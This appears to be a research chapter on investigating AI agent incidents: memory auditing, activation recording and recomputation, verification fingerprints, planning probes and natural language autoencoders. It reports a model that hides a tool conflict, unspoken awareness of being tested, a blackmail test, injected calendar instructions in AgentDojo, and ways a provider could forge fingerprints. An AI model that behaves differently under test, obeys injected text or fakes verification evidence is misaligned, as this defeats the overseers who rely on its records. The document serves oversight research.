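In *Delivered, Not Used*, Xu, Li and Xu (2026) recorded memory at the moment an agent received it. Their system, MemUse, saves every request to the model and marks the text that came from memory. It checks each marked passage against the saved request to determine whether the model received the whole entry or a clipped version. It also reconstructs what else was in the prompt.

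A language model then judges whether each entry was relevant, accurate and new, whether the agent acted on it, and whether this helped. The model has to cite steps in the log, and a program checks that the model has read the cited steps in full.

In one example from the judge's instructions, a memory entry recommends a delay between retries in `fetch()`. The agent receives the entry at step 6 and adds a delay at step 7 without mentioning the entry. The judge's verdict depends on what the log contains at step 4.

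| Agent's behavior at step 4 | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Plans to add a delay | The earlier plan explains the action |
| Asks whether the retries need a delay | Undetermined |
| Only prints the code of `fetch()` | The agent acted on the entry |

The entry and the action are the same in all three cases, so a log that begins at step 6 cannot settle the question.

Xu and colleagues applied MemUse to 8,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, covering 500 tasks and three memory systems, one of them in two configurations. Success rates with memory ranged from 72.65% to 73.35%, compared with 72.95% without it. These similar rates alone do not show whether the agents used their memory.

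Depending on the system, 71.5–98.6% of the entries in an average delivery were irrelevant, and the agents did not use 51.3–79.7% of the relevant ones. Of the 714 entries the agents acted on, the judge found that 421 helped, 16 did harm and 64 had no effect. It could not determine the effect of the other 213.

In just over half of the 714 cases, the agent received the entry at one step and first acted on it at a later step. An investigator who checks only the next action would miss these cases.

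Final outcomes were a poor guide to the effect of memory. Of the 383 runs with helpful entries and a test result, 89 failed. One run succeeded even though a memory entry about a different bug sent the agent to the wrong part of the program for several steps. Seventy-one runs with memory solved tasks that all four runs without memory had failed, but only six of them contained an entry that the judge considered helpful, so most of these successes were probably ordinary variation between runs.

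MemUse observes runs without changing them, so its verdicts are inferences from a log. "Unused" means that the judge found no sign of use, but an entry could influence a choice without leaving a trace in the text. The researchers did not measure how often human judges would agree. They also gave the judge the reference solution for each task, which most investigators won't have. Removing an entry and resampling would be a stronger test of any single verdict.

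### Which part of the memory matters

Even if a memory clearly affects a decision, it may be unclear what the agent relied on. Suppose a log lists strategy A with a score of 0.9, followed by strategy B with 0.1, and the agent chooses A. It may have compared the scores, or it may always pick the first entry.

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *REPLAYLENS*, tested such explanations by changing one relation in the stored history at a time, rebuilding the agent's memory from the altered history, and having the agent make the same decision again. One change swapped the scores between actions. Another moved each action and its score together to a different position, and a third renamed the actions in both the history and the list of options. A fourth moved the names but left the scores in place, which changed both the pairing and the position.

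If the agent compares scores, swapping them will make it choose B, but moving the intact pairs will not. If it always picks the first entry, moving the pairs will change its choice.

The researchers applied this to two kinds of *memory writer*, the part of an agent that turns past records into stored memory. One adds up the scores for each action, and the other is a small recurrent network trained to choose the action with the highest total. They trained five pairs, and the two writers in each pair made identical decisions on the original histories and with an empty memory.

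Moving the intact pairs changed none of the adding writers' decisions, but it changed between 53.8% and 79.6% of the recurrent writers' decisions. Moving the pairs leaves every total the same, so the recurrent networks had come to depend on the order of the records, which was irrelevant to the task. No test on the original histories would have revealed this dependence. Moore's theory describes this limit for agents whose outputs match on all the logged inputs.

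GPT-6 Astra behaved more like the adding writers. It had to choose one of four ways of selecting data, based on 24 past results. After a correction for variation between repeated calls, swapping the scores changed about 81% of its decisions, and moving intact pairs changed none. It always chose the action with the highest average score. The paper presents this as a description of the model's behavior, not of its internal mechanism.

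The storage system can make an agent's decisions depend on the order of events even if the model does not. One of the tested stores held 16 records and, when full, dropped those that had arrived first. Loading the same events in a different order therefore changed which records it kept. In the final test, this altered about 57% of decisions, but their average quality fell only from 0.673 to 0.668. An operator who restores such a store from an unordered backup could get an agent that makes different decisions and not notice any change in its performance.

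Wrong scores in memory can lead an agent to worse designs even after it runs new experiments. In another test, GPT-6 Astra received the results of eight past experiments, ran three new ones and then submitted a final design. Its designs scored 0.618 on a hidden test with the original history and 0.359 when the scores in that history were swapped. A program that ran three experiments at random and submitted the design with the best recorded result scored 0.443 with the same swapped scores.

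The effect was smaller in a code-debugging test with 24 bugs. Swapping the scores of past patches changed the agent's first patch in 60.4% of runs, but its final patch in only 16.7%.

These tests used short lists of options, and every record in the histories had a clear action, score and position. An agent's free-form notes are harder to rearrange in this way. The method also requires the events as they were before the memory writer processed them, because the investigator has to rebuild the memory.

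### Memory events to record

These experiments suggest what a log should contain if someone may later need to reconstruct an agent's memory.

| Record | What it helps establish |
|---|---|
| Versioned snapshots of the whole store, including any search index | What the agent could have found at a given moment |
| Every write, update and deletion, in order, with its time and source | Where each entry came from and when it changed |
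| Every search query and the items returned | Whether the search missed something in the store |
| The text before and after compaction or any other rewriting | What left the context and what replaced it |
| The exact assembled prompt for every model call | What reached the model, and whether it was clipped |

Snapshots alone can miss changes made between them. If the shop copies its notes file every night, an account number could change from 5082 to 4417 and back during the day, and no copy would show the change. *ChronoMem* (2026) combines an append-only log of every memory write with snapshots of the entire memory. The snapshots let it restore an earlier version without repeating all the writes from the beginning.

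An operator who kept no snapshots of an agent's memory may still be able to recover old versions from its logs. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) examines OpenClaw, an agent that keeps its memory mainly in plain text files. OpenClaw's session log contains the agent's reads, writes and edits with their contents, so an investigator can rebuild earlier versions of a file. But if a person changed the file in a text editor, the change would appear in the log only once the agent read the file again.

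The log should also distinguish when a fact was true from when the memory recorded it, as *LEDGER* (2026) does. Suppose Anna Berg changed accounts on May 10, and the shop's agent learned of it on May 20. A refund to her old account on May 15 was wrong, but the agent's memory matched the information it had received by then. *LEDGER* keeps outdated values available for questions about the past, but not deleted ones. If a user asks for a deletion, the operator may have to remove the text, but a record of when the deletion happened would at least alert investigators to the gap.

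*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing agents' evidence, recommends recording the query for each search, the returned items, their sources and whether the items were still valid. It also recommends linking each item to the actions it influenced. Software can record the query and the items as they occur, but a link to a later action has to be inferred, and it can depend on what the agent had planned two steps earlier, as the `fetch()` example shows. Operators should store these links separately from the recorded events so that an investigator can check them.

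## Recording activations or recomputing them from the log

A log of full prompts can show that the note about account 4417 reached the model. To examine what the model did with it, an investigator needs the activations from that step. The operator can save them while the agent runs, or keep the tokens and the weights so that someone can recompute them later by forced re-execution. Saved activations are the values from the original run, and they remain available even if the model does not. Recomputing takes far less storage and lets the investigator choose, after the incident, which layers to examine.

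### The storage sum

Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 70B has 70 billion parameters and 80 layers. Each layer passes on a list of 8,192 numbers for every token, normally at 2 bytes per number. Saving one such list per layer takes

$$80 \times 8{,}192 \times 2 = 1{,}310{,}720 \text{ bytes} \approx 1.3 \text{ MB}$$

per token, or 131 GB for a run of 100,000 tokens. The token numbers take 4 bytes each, so the same run needs only 0.4 MB. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, give a figure that fits this sum: 6.7 terabytes for the last layer alone over 100,000 queries of 4,096 tokens each, or about 16 KB per token.

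The 131 GB figure excludes everything the model computes inside each layer. Storing that too would make the total several times larger. The figure also holds only if the operator stores each token's activations once. An agent sends mostly the same text to the model at every step, and the activations for the unchanged beginning stay the same, apart from rounding. But if the harness edits an early line, every token after that line gets new activations.

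Saving activations also requires access to the serving software's internals. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* points out that vLLM's public interface exposes only token probabilities. Programmers can attach code to the model's internal layers, but this code tends to break between versions and does not work with one of the engine's standard speed-ups.

Recomputing takes processor time instead. The same paper approximates a model's computation as two operations per parameter per token, which gives $2 \times 70 \text{ billion} \times 100{,}000 = 1.4 \times 10^{16}$ operations for this run. This omits part of the attention computation, and including it would roughly triple the total at this length. Even then, recomputing the whole run at 400 trillion operations per second would take less than two minutes. Recomputing is much cheaper than recording unless investigators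 examine a large share of all runs.

### Why the recorded tokens keep the run on course

In ordinary re-execution, if a rounding difference changes the choice from "4417" to "5082", the new run continues from "5082", and its later activations are computed from a different text. In forced re-execution, the software feeds in "4417" regardless of the model's new choice, so the next position follows the same text as in the original run. The investigator can also note the disagreement, which suggests that the original choice was close.

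Recomputing activations from the log is faster than generating the original text because the text already exists, so the model can process many tokens at once instead of one at a time. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, put the speedup at three to five times.

Small numerical differences remain, and they affect later positions because attention uses results from earlier tokens. Ong and colleagues found that these errors grow only moderately over the 2,048 generated tokens they checked. As the theory section showed, the tokens and weights determine the activations up to rounding, and these measurements indicate that the rounding error stays manageable over that length.

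Chen (2026) compared the two kinds of re-run in *Lingtai*. Chen summarized a small coding model's activations by how much they resembled each of a set of named programming concepts, and archived these summaries for 402 completed tasks. Feeding the recorded text back in reproduced the archived summaries almost exactly, with a cosine similarity of 0.99996, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. When the model wrote a fresh answer to an archived task, the original run of that task was the closest match only about 8% of the time.

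The fresh answers were sampled at a temperature of 0.7, while the archived ones always used the top-scoring token, so rounding was not the main reason for the 8%. The result still shows that activations from a new answer to the same prompt are a poor substitute for those from the recorded run.

### Saving only some of the activations

An operator can store much less than 131 GB by choosing layers or moments in advance. For the 70-billion-parameter model, one layer takes 16 KB per token, or 1.6 GB for the whole run. If the agent makes 200 tool calls and the operator stores one layer at the last token before each call, the total is 3.3 MB. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (Sinha, 2026) used this kind of selection to study unsafe tool calls, with layer 20 of a 28-layer model.

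The operator may record activations at the wrong layer or token. In Anna Berg's case, the model may have chosen account 4417 while reading the note, hundreds of tokens before the payment call. A single list of activations saved just before the call might contain the account number but not show how the model chose it. The investigator could recompute the activations at the other layers and tokens, and check the result against the saved list.

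Another compromise is to save a summary of the activations at every token. Chen's 161-number summary for a code model slowed generation by 0.7–1.6% and did not change the generated tokens. An investigator can use such a summary only for the questions its designer had in mind, and cannot recover the full activations from it.

### TOPLOC's fingerprints

Like investigators, researchers who want to check whether a company ran the model it advertised need to know whether recomputed activations match the originals. Storing the originals takes a lot of space, so their solution is to store a small fingerprint of the activations during the run.

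TOPLOC takes the 128 largest numbers by absolute value from the last layer once every 32 generated tokens. It encodes their values and positions in a 258-byte fingerprint, or about 8 bytes per token. At that rate, a run of 100,000 generated tokens would need 0.8 MB. A checker later runs the model over the recorded text and compares the recomputed numbers with the fingerprint.

The method uses the largest numbers because rounding affects them least. A 16-bit number has an *exponent*, which gives its rough size, and a *mantissa*, which gives its digits. Ong and colleagues compared exponents at the 2,048th generated token of 2,000 answers. The exponents matched exactly for 99.5% of the 128 largest numbers and 91.5% of all 4,096 numbers in the layer.

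For the usual 16-bit format, TOPLOC rejects a fingerprint if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ. It also rejects the fingerprint if, where the exponents agree, the mantissa differences have a mean above 10 or a median above 8. The mantissa has 128 possible values, so a difference of 10 is about 4–8% of the number's size.

| Test | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Same model, different GPUs | At most 20 |
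| Same model, different attention kernels | At most 28 |
| Altered prompt | At least 67 |
| Different model | At least 125 |

These ranges don't overlap, so the method made no mistakes in the tests. The tests included Llama 3.1 8B and ran on Nvidia A100 and RTX 4090 GPUs.

The altered prompts told the model to advertise vitamins, avoid the subject of poverty or always praise tacos. Some of these added instructions were only four tokens long, but they affected the whole answer. Ong and colleagues warn that smaller changes to a prompt are harder to detect. If the shop's log contained "5082" where the model had read "4417", the log might still pass the fingerprint check. The investigator can test this by running the model on both versions and seeing whether the check rejects one of them.

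Ong and colleagues also found only a small margin between 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic. *TensorCommitments* (2026) describes a method that checks selected layers instead of only the last one. It reports its largest advantage over TOPLOC when a provider replaces part of the model with an approximation.

### DiFR's two tests

DiFR includes one test that needs only the tokens and one that also uses activations. The token test relies on a common way of sampling, in which the software adds a random number to each token's score and picks the highest total. With the recorded seed, the checker can regenerate the same random numbers. If $\ell_i$ is the recomputed score of token $i$, $g_i$ its random number and $T$ the temperature, the test measures

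$$\delta = \max_i(\ell_i + T g_i) - (\ell_{t} + T g_{t}),$$

where $t$ is the recorded token. Suppose the temperature is 1, the recorded token is "4417", and its total comes to 10.45 in the recomputation. If "5082" gets 10.50, then $\delta$ is 0.05, a gap that rounding could explain. A gap of 3 would point to a different model, prompt or seed.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three models in nine configurations each, generating about a million tokens per configuration for each model. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly under a shared seed. Within 300 tokens, the test reliably detected a model whose weights had been reduced to 4 bits, with a score above 0.999 on a scale where 1 is perfect detection. Detecting 8-bit storage of the attention cache typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

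The second test, Activation-DiFR, compresses a list of activations $a$ into a much shorter list $f = Pa$, where $P$ is a matrix of random directions that both sides generate from the same seed. The checker computes its own version $\hat f$ and measures the distance $\lVert f - \hat f \rVert$. Projecting onto random directions approximately preserves distances, so a large difference between the activations normally produces a large difference between the short lists. This test detected the 4-bit model from two tokens.

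The storage it needs depends heavily on whether the checker has the same hardware. The table gives the average bytes per token needed to detect the 8-bit cache with a score of at least 0.999, at a false alarm rate below 1%.

| Model and GPUs | Activation-DiFR | TOPLOC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, H200 for both runs | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, H200 for both runs | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, A100 first, then H200 | 7.25 | 32 |

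Even 32 bytes per token is far less than 1.3 MB. But subtle changes are harder to tell from rounding when the hardware differs, and differences in software can have the same effect. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest gaps between two legitimate inference programs were about as big as those caused by the 8-bit cache, so Karvonen and colleagues left one of the programs out of their main comparison. An investigator who uses different software may get activations from a numerically slightly different model.

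### Recomputing every bit

Exact recomputation is possible, but standard engines rarely achieve it. Qin and colleagues had an engine generate answers, then fed the same text to a separate engine and compared the token scores at each position. With vLLM's standard settings, the scores matched bit for bit in 53 of 384 comparisons for Llama 3.1 8B and in 5 of 384 for Gemma 3 4B.

Batch invariance alone doesn't solve this problem. With one of its attention kernels, SGLang's deterministic mode passed every batch test on Llama 3.1 8B but matched in only 3 of the 384 comparisons. Generation processes one new token at a time, while forced re-execution processes many together, and an engine may use different arithmetic for the two. Feeding in the recorded tokens one by one removes this difference but loses the speed gained by processing them together. Vosti matched in all 384 comparisons for both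 models without this workaround.

Different GPUs can round differently even when they run the same program. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give this example:

$$65504 \times 1 + 1 \times 0.001 - 65504 \times 1 + 1 \times 0.001.$$

For one calculation whose exact answer is 0.002, an Nvidia A100 gives 0.0020 and an L40S gives 0. Hawkeye reproduces each GPU's matrix multiplication on an ordinary processor, and its results matched every bit in tests on three generations of Nvidia GPU.

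*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* extends this approach to the other operations in a language model. Its emulator reproduced the attention calculations of one layer of Qwen3 4B at 4,000 tokens with no differences in 71 million numbers. It also matched the rest of the layer on four types of GPU. Emulation is slow, but it may let an investigator work without the original hardware, as long as the log identifies that hardware.

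The log must also record the software version. In the paper, the activations of Qwen 2.5 7B differed by 1–5% between versions 11.8 and 12.1 of CUDA, Nvidia's GPU software, but did not differ between versions 12.8 and 12.9. Exact recomputation also required the batch size at each step, but not the text of the other requests in the batch.

If recomputation is exact, the operator can replace a tolerant fingerprint with a hash, which changes if any bit does. The paper suggests hashing the last layer's activations at the end of a long text. A match is strong evidence that all the computation that produced those activations was the same, since even one changed digit in a note would normally change the hash. But any harmless rounding difference also changes the hash, and the hash doesn't show how large the difference was.

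### What a match proves

If a fingerprint from Anna Berg's refund matches the recomputed activations, the investigator has good evidence, within the limits of the test, that the stated model processed the recorded text. This helps if the shop and its provider disagree about which model ran, or if someone may have edited the log.

Karvonen and colleagues describe activation fingerprints as evidence of "reconstructability". A matching fingerprint does not prove that the model wrote the text, because a provider could write an answer by hand, run the model over it and save a valid fingerprint. The provider could do the same with an invented chain of thought. DiFR's token test is harder to pass this way because each token must also fit the recorded seed.

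A match does not explain the refund, and neither does an exact repeat. To explain it, the investigator still has to interpret the activations, or change them and see what happens.

### When recomputation fails

If the provider has deleted a retired model's weights, nobody can recompute its activations, and only saved ones remain. A silent update is harder to notice than a deleted model because the model name in the log still works. *IMMACULATE* (2026) measures how far such changes move a model's next-token probabilities from those of a full-precision reference. For a Llama 3 model, more than 10% of the probability shifted between tokens in 0.017% of cases with ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, in 1.7% with 8-bit arithmetic, and in 11% when a different model replaced it.

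Operators can watch for silent updates by sending the same test prompts regularly. *Token Arena* (2026), a benchmark of commercial model services, uses 1,024 fixed prompts and flags services whose output probabilities differ from those of the model's developer. Regular tests of this kind could show that a model changed between the refund and the investigation, but they cannot recover the old weights.

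The prompt can also be wrong in ways that are easy to miss. Suppose the shop's log stores the system prompt, the note and the customer's message in separate fields, and the investigator joins them using the current template. If a line break has been added to the template since the refund, every token after it gets different activations. Sinha labels each activation by whether it came from the exact saved prompt or a reconstructed one, because the reconstruction may have produced an apparent signal. Even the exact text may not be enough, since the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. The model may have written "4417" as "44" and "17", while the investigator's software splits it into "441" and "7". The log should therefore keep the token IDs as well as the text.

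Missing reasoning is more serious because it may run to thousands of tokens. If an operator has only a summary and feeds that in instead, the model processes text that wasn't in the original run, which affects every later activation. For images, a log entry such as "screenshot of order page" is useless for recomputation, and even the image file may not be enough if the software resized it before the model received it. For tool results, the log needs the text exactly as it entered the prompt, including any truncation.

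For agents like Dreamer, the log must also include their random codes, because without them forced re-execution gives only a range of possible states. Saving the state itself may be simpler, and a recurrent vector of 4,096 two-byte numbers takes only 8 KB per step.

Outside investigators usually don't have the weights. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, points out that customers of closed models can't use TOPLOC or DiFR because they have neither the weights nor the full context. Song proposes that the provider publish a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the weights and hidden prompts without revealing them, and attach to each answer a proof that also covers hidden reasoning. The proof checks only a sample of the computation, though, and under the default settings a provider could get just under half of the computation wrong and still pass.

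Such proofs are also slow for large models. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which describes another sampled method, reports about 13.9 hours for a single inference with Llama 2 70B. Song's proofs deliberately hide the activations, so Anna Berg's lawyer could use one to check that the provider ran the model it had committed to, but would need the provider's cooperation to see any of the activations from the refund decision.

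## Experiments comparing internal readings with the visible record

Saving or recomputing activations is worthwhile only if the activations reveal something that a careful reader of the log would miss. Some of the clearest tests use small agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. These agents write no text, so a log of a game contains only the boards and the moves.

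### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

A Sokoban player can push boxes but not pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) agents play the game well. They are recurrent networks that carry a list of numbers for every square of the board from one step to the next. They learned by trial and error, without being given a model of the game, and they solve more levels when they get extra computing time before their first move. Simpler rules can also produce behavior that looks like planning, as the two-step task showed, so this improvement alone doesn't show that the agents plan.

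Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in the activations of such an agent. They guessed that it would store its plan square by square. For each square, they asked whether the agent would later push a box off it and, if so, whether up, down, left or right. They asked a similar question about the agent's own steps. The right answers depend on what the agent goes on to do, so nobody can know them until the game ends.

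To read the answers from the activations, the researchers trained *linear probes*, which are very simple classifiers. For each possible answer $k$, a probe computes a score

$$l_k = w_k \cdot g,$$

where $g$ is the list of 32 numbers that one layer stores for the square and $w_k$ is a list of 32 learned weights. The probe predicts the answer with the highest score. With five answers it has only 160 weights, so it's unlikely to be working out a route by itself.

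The probes predicted the agent's future moves far better than similar probes given only the board. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, the plans they decoded became more accurate during the wait.

The comparison with the board is a weak test because no linear probe can solve a Sokoban level. A good Sokoban solver might predict many of the same moves from the board alone.

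Activations can also change how an investigator interprets the moves. A related network sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, which would look like confusion in a log. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that the network's internal plan grows longer and better over the first few steps and eventually predicts moves about 50 steps ahead. They concluded that the network circles because this gives it more time to compute.

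### Editing the plan

A probe can find information that the network never uses, even if that information helps predict the agent's moves. To learn whether a decoded plan affects the moves, researchers have to change the plan inside the network and see what the agent does.

Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short route. They edited its stored activations by adding a probe's weights to them:

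$$g' = g + w_k.$$

On the short route, the researchers added the weights for "never". At the start of the long route, they added the weights for the direction that leads into it. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the edits with random weights of similar size.

| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own path, probe's weights | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
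| Agent's own path, random weights | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's path, probe's weights | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's path, random weights | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random edits, used as a control, sent the agent along the long path in about 30% of levels. Edits using the probe's weights did this much more often, which is good evidence that the agent acts on the plan the probe reads.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) read a DRC network's plan without probes. The network has 96 channels, each of which stores one number per square. The researchers inspected them all and found that 59 hold parts of planned routes. For example, a channel may have high values on every square from which the agent will push a box to the right. The network extends these routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and negative values at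 walls make it abandon routes that don't work.

When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, separate channels store the later push until the first box has passed. A log of the moves so far contains no trace of that later push.

The researchers also erased what some channels had carried over from the previous step, while letting the network recompute their values from the current board. Doing this to the 59 route channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, and doing it to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Group size explains only part of the difference, since erasing a random 37 of the route channels still cut the rate by 41.3%. The agent therefore carries its plan forward as internal state and plays much worse without it.

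Some edits forced a different move far more reliably than others. Edits to the channels that hold the next move worked at least 98.9% of the time, compared with 86.3% for edits to the box-movement channels and 20.7% for edits based on a probe for the agent's own movement. The last figure may be low partly because the plan for the agent's own path matters only when it isn't pushing a box. Still, weights that a probe has learned for prediction can work poorly for steering.

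All of this evidence comes from small networks whose memory is laid out like the game board. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in an agent that plays a version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

### What activations can add to a text log

As the theory section showed, the complete tokens and the weights together determine a language model's activations, apart from rounding differences. But a person reading the log can't compute those activations in their head. They can see that the line "Berg: account 4417" was in the prompt, but not whether the model associated it with Anna Berg. The activations contain the results of the model's processing, and a good tool may make some of those results readable.

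Someone who has only the text can partly make up for the lack of internal readings by studying how the model behaved in similar cases. A fair test of a tool that reads the model's internals should therefore compare it with the best available reader of the same text.

### Natural language autoencoders

A probe answers only the question its designer chose. A *natural language autoencoder* describes an activation in free text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained such systems for three Claude models. They work in four steps:

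1. The researchers take the list of numbers that one layer of the model computes for one token.
2. A copy of the model, the *verbalizer*, receives this list in place of a token in a fixed prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
3. A shortened copy of the model, the *reconstructor*, reads only the description and tries to produce the original list.
4. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a close match, and adjusts the reconstructor to make the match closer.

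The reconstruction score compares the error with the error from always guessing the average activation. If $h$ is the original list, $\hat h$ the reconstruction and $\bar h$ the average over many texts, the score is

$$1 - \frac{\text{mean of } \lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2}{\text{mean of } \lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}.$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. If guessing the average gives a mean squared error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the score is 0.7. The finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

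A description can score well without being true or even readable. Before the main training, both copies learned from text summaries written by another Claude model, which gave the descriptions their readable style. In early experiments without this preparation, some runs began producing garbled text while the score went up.

In one example, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude answered 491 without mentioning the conflict. Investigators find mismatches like this in agent logs, but this log doesn't show the cause. Claude might have misread the result, distrusted it or worked out the answer beforehand.

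The descriptions suggested that Claude had computed 491 before calling the tool and later gone back to that number. They mentioned deception only at the token where Claude gave the answer, so the researchers concluded that Claude had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. A separate method, which traces how much internal features contribute to an output, also found the early calculation.

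Researchers can edit the descriptions too. Before finishing a rhyme, Claude appeared to be planning to end it with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit words in the description to mouse words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to Claude's activations. With a strong enough edit, "rabbit" disappeared and most endings used "mouse" or "house". The edit worked cleanly only about half the time.

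### Unspoken awareness of being tested

A model that recognizes a safety test may behave better than it would in real use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for this recognition in Claude Opus 4.6, including when its text never mentioned a test. For each transcript, they took 50 random tokens from the model's responses and had the verbalizer describe the activations at each one. If another model judged that any of the 50 descriptions indicated that Claude was aware of a test, they counted the transcript as showing test awareness.

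*Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's shorter account of the work, reports how often internal readings suggested that Claude suspected it was being tested. The rate was 16% on a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, although Claude never voiced this suspicion there. It was 26% on SWE-bench Verified and under 1% on real conversations from users who had allowed Anthropic to train on their data. The rate exceeded 5% on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested.

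These percentages depend on how many tokens the researchers sampled. Suppose the judging model wrongly flagged one description in 200, and the errors were independent. The share of transcripts that counted as aware would then be

$$1 - 0.995^{50} \approx 22\%.$$

The low rate on real conversations means that false alarms are much rarer there, but they could be more common on benchmark problems, whose text looks more like a test. To check whether the measure moved in the right direction, the researchers rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, and the rate stayed the same or fell on every one. They recommend using the rates only for comparisons, because nobody knows how a rate of 26% relates to what the model believed.

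The measure can also miss awareness that the text states openly. In a test where Claude could blackmail an engineer, the sampled activations showed suspicion in fewer transcripts than the text did. The suspicious passages were short, so a sample of 50 random tokens often missed them, and even the tokens next to them showed no sign of suspicion. Reading the whole log would detect more of the suspicion in this test.

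### Invented details

The researchers warn that the descriptions can contain invented claims. One contained a false claim that the text included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket". Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several nearby tokens. An investigator can check a claim about the prompt against the log, but not a claim about what the model intended. Anthropic therefore looks for support from other methods before fully trusting a finding.

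For Anna Berg's refund, a description that included "two customers with similar names" would be a useful lead. If a description included account number 4417, the number might be accurate or fabricated by the verbalizer.

The amount of output required also limits how much of a run can be described. At about 500 tokens per description, describing every token in a 100,000-token run would take 50 million tokens. According to the paper, full coverage is impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens, so an investigator has to choose which tokens to examine.

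### Exposure and commitment

Sinha compared activations directly with the visible text. The study uses AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the data an agent reads. In one case, a user asks when their next yoga class is, and a calendar entry contains an instruction to send an email first. *Exposure* means the agent has malicious text in its context, and *commitment* means it goes on to make the unsafe tool call.

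The main test covers 280 cases with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. 40 cases had no attack. In 99, the model saw the malicious text but did not make the unsafe call, and in 141 it saw the text and made the call. Each case has three steps, and the tool call comes at the third, so a useful warning has to come before the call.

Sinha scored the detectors by *AUROC*, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen unsafe case a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. Suppose three unsafe cases score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two safe ones score 0.5 and 0.2. The unsafe case scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average.

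A probe trained to separate the unsafe cases from all the others mostly learned to recognize whether the model had seen the attack. It flagged all 141 unsafe cases before the tool call, but also all 99 cases in which the model saw the attack and stayed safe, and 18 of the 40 with no attack. Among the cases in which the model saw the attack, the probe's AUROC for predicting the unsafe call was only 0.672.

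A mixed test can hide this problem. Imagine a detector that recognizes malicious text perfectly but knows nothing about the model's choice. It would rank every unsafe case above the 40 clean ones and tie with the 99 safe exposed ones. Counting ties as half, its AUROC would be

$$\frac{40 + 0.5 \times 99}{139} \approx 0.64,$$

which is better than chance even though it can't predict the model's choice at all.

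Sinha then trained new detectors on the exposed cases alone. A probe on the activations before the tool call reached an AUROC of 0.853. A text baseline, which counted words and word pairs in the visible prompt and gave more weight to rare ones, reached 0.855. Two other models gave similar results. The last two columns show averages on user tasks the detectors had not seen in training.

| Model | Activations | Text | Activations, new tasks | Text, new tasks |
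|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.853 | 0.855 | 0.795 | 0.780 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.896 | 0.945 | 0.856 | 0.806 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.912 | 0.921 | 0.905 | 0.905 |

The activations would have looked clearly better against a weaker text baseline, a simpler word-counting method that scored 0.793 on Qwen and 0.673 on new tasks.

Neither detector is reliable enough to classify individual cases. With the threshold set to catch 90% of the unsafe cases, the probe flagged 34% of the exposed cases that stayed safe, and the text baseline flagged 39%. Sinha did not edit any activations, so the 0.853 doesn't show that the model used the information the probe found.

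### Where the activations helped

The activation probe detected exposure best, separating exposed from clean cases perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000. The two trained text methods scored 0.908 and 0.790, but when Sinha gave Qwen the visible text and asked how likely it was to contain an attack, its ratings scored 0.985. Activations may still be the better option when an investigator can't see the text or sees only a cleaned-up version.

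Qwen was much worse at predicting its own behavior. When Sinha asked how likely it was to comply with the attack, its ratings scored 0.615. A model's answer about what it would have done is weak evidence for an investigator.

The results were mixed when the detectors faced new kinds of attack. On four other attack wordings, the text baseline scored 0.794 and a simpler activation probe scored 0.756. On a set of travel tasks, the simpler probe scored higher, at 0.837 against 0.717 for the text baseline, but only 15 of those cases were unsafe. The two scored almost the same on both sets combined. The probe that had scored 0.853 fell to 0.572 on the new wordings and 0.684 on the travel tasks.

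Sinha also used a natural language autoencoder to describe the same activations. With one description per activation, a classifier trained on them scored only 0.570 at predicting the unsafe call. Using three raised the score to 0.704. Some descriptions of the yoga cases mentioned trades and harvesting errors, which appeared in neither the task nor the attack.

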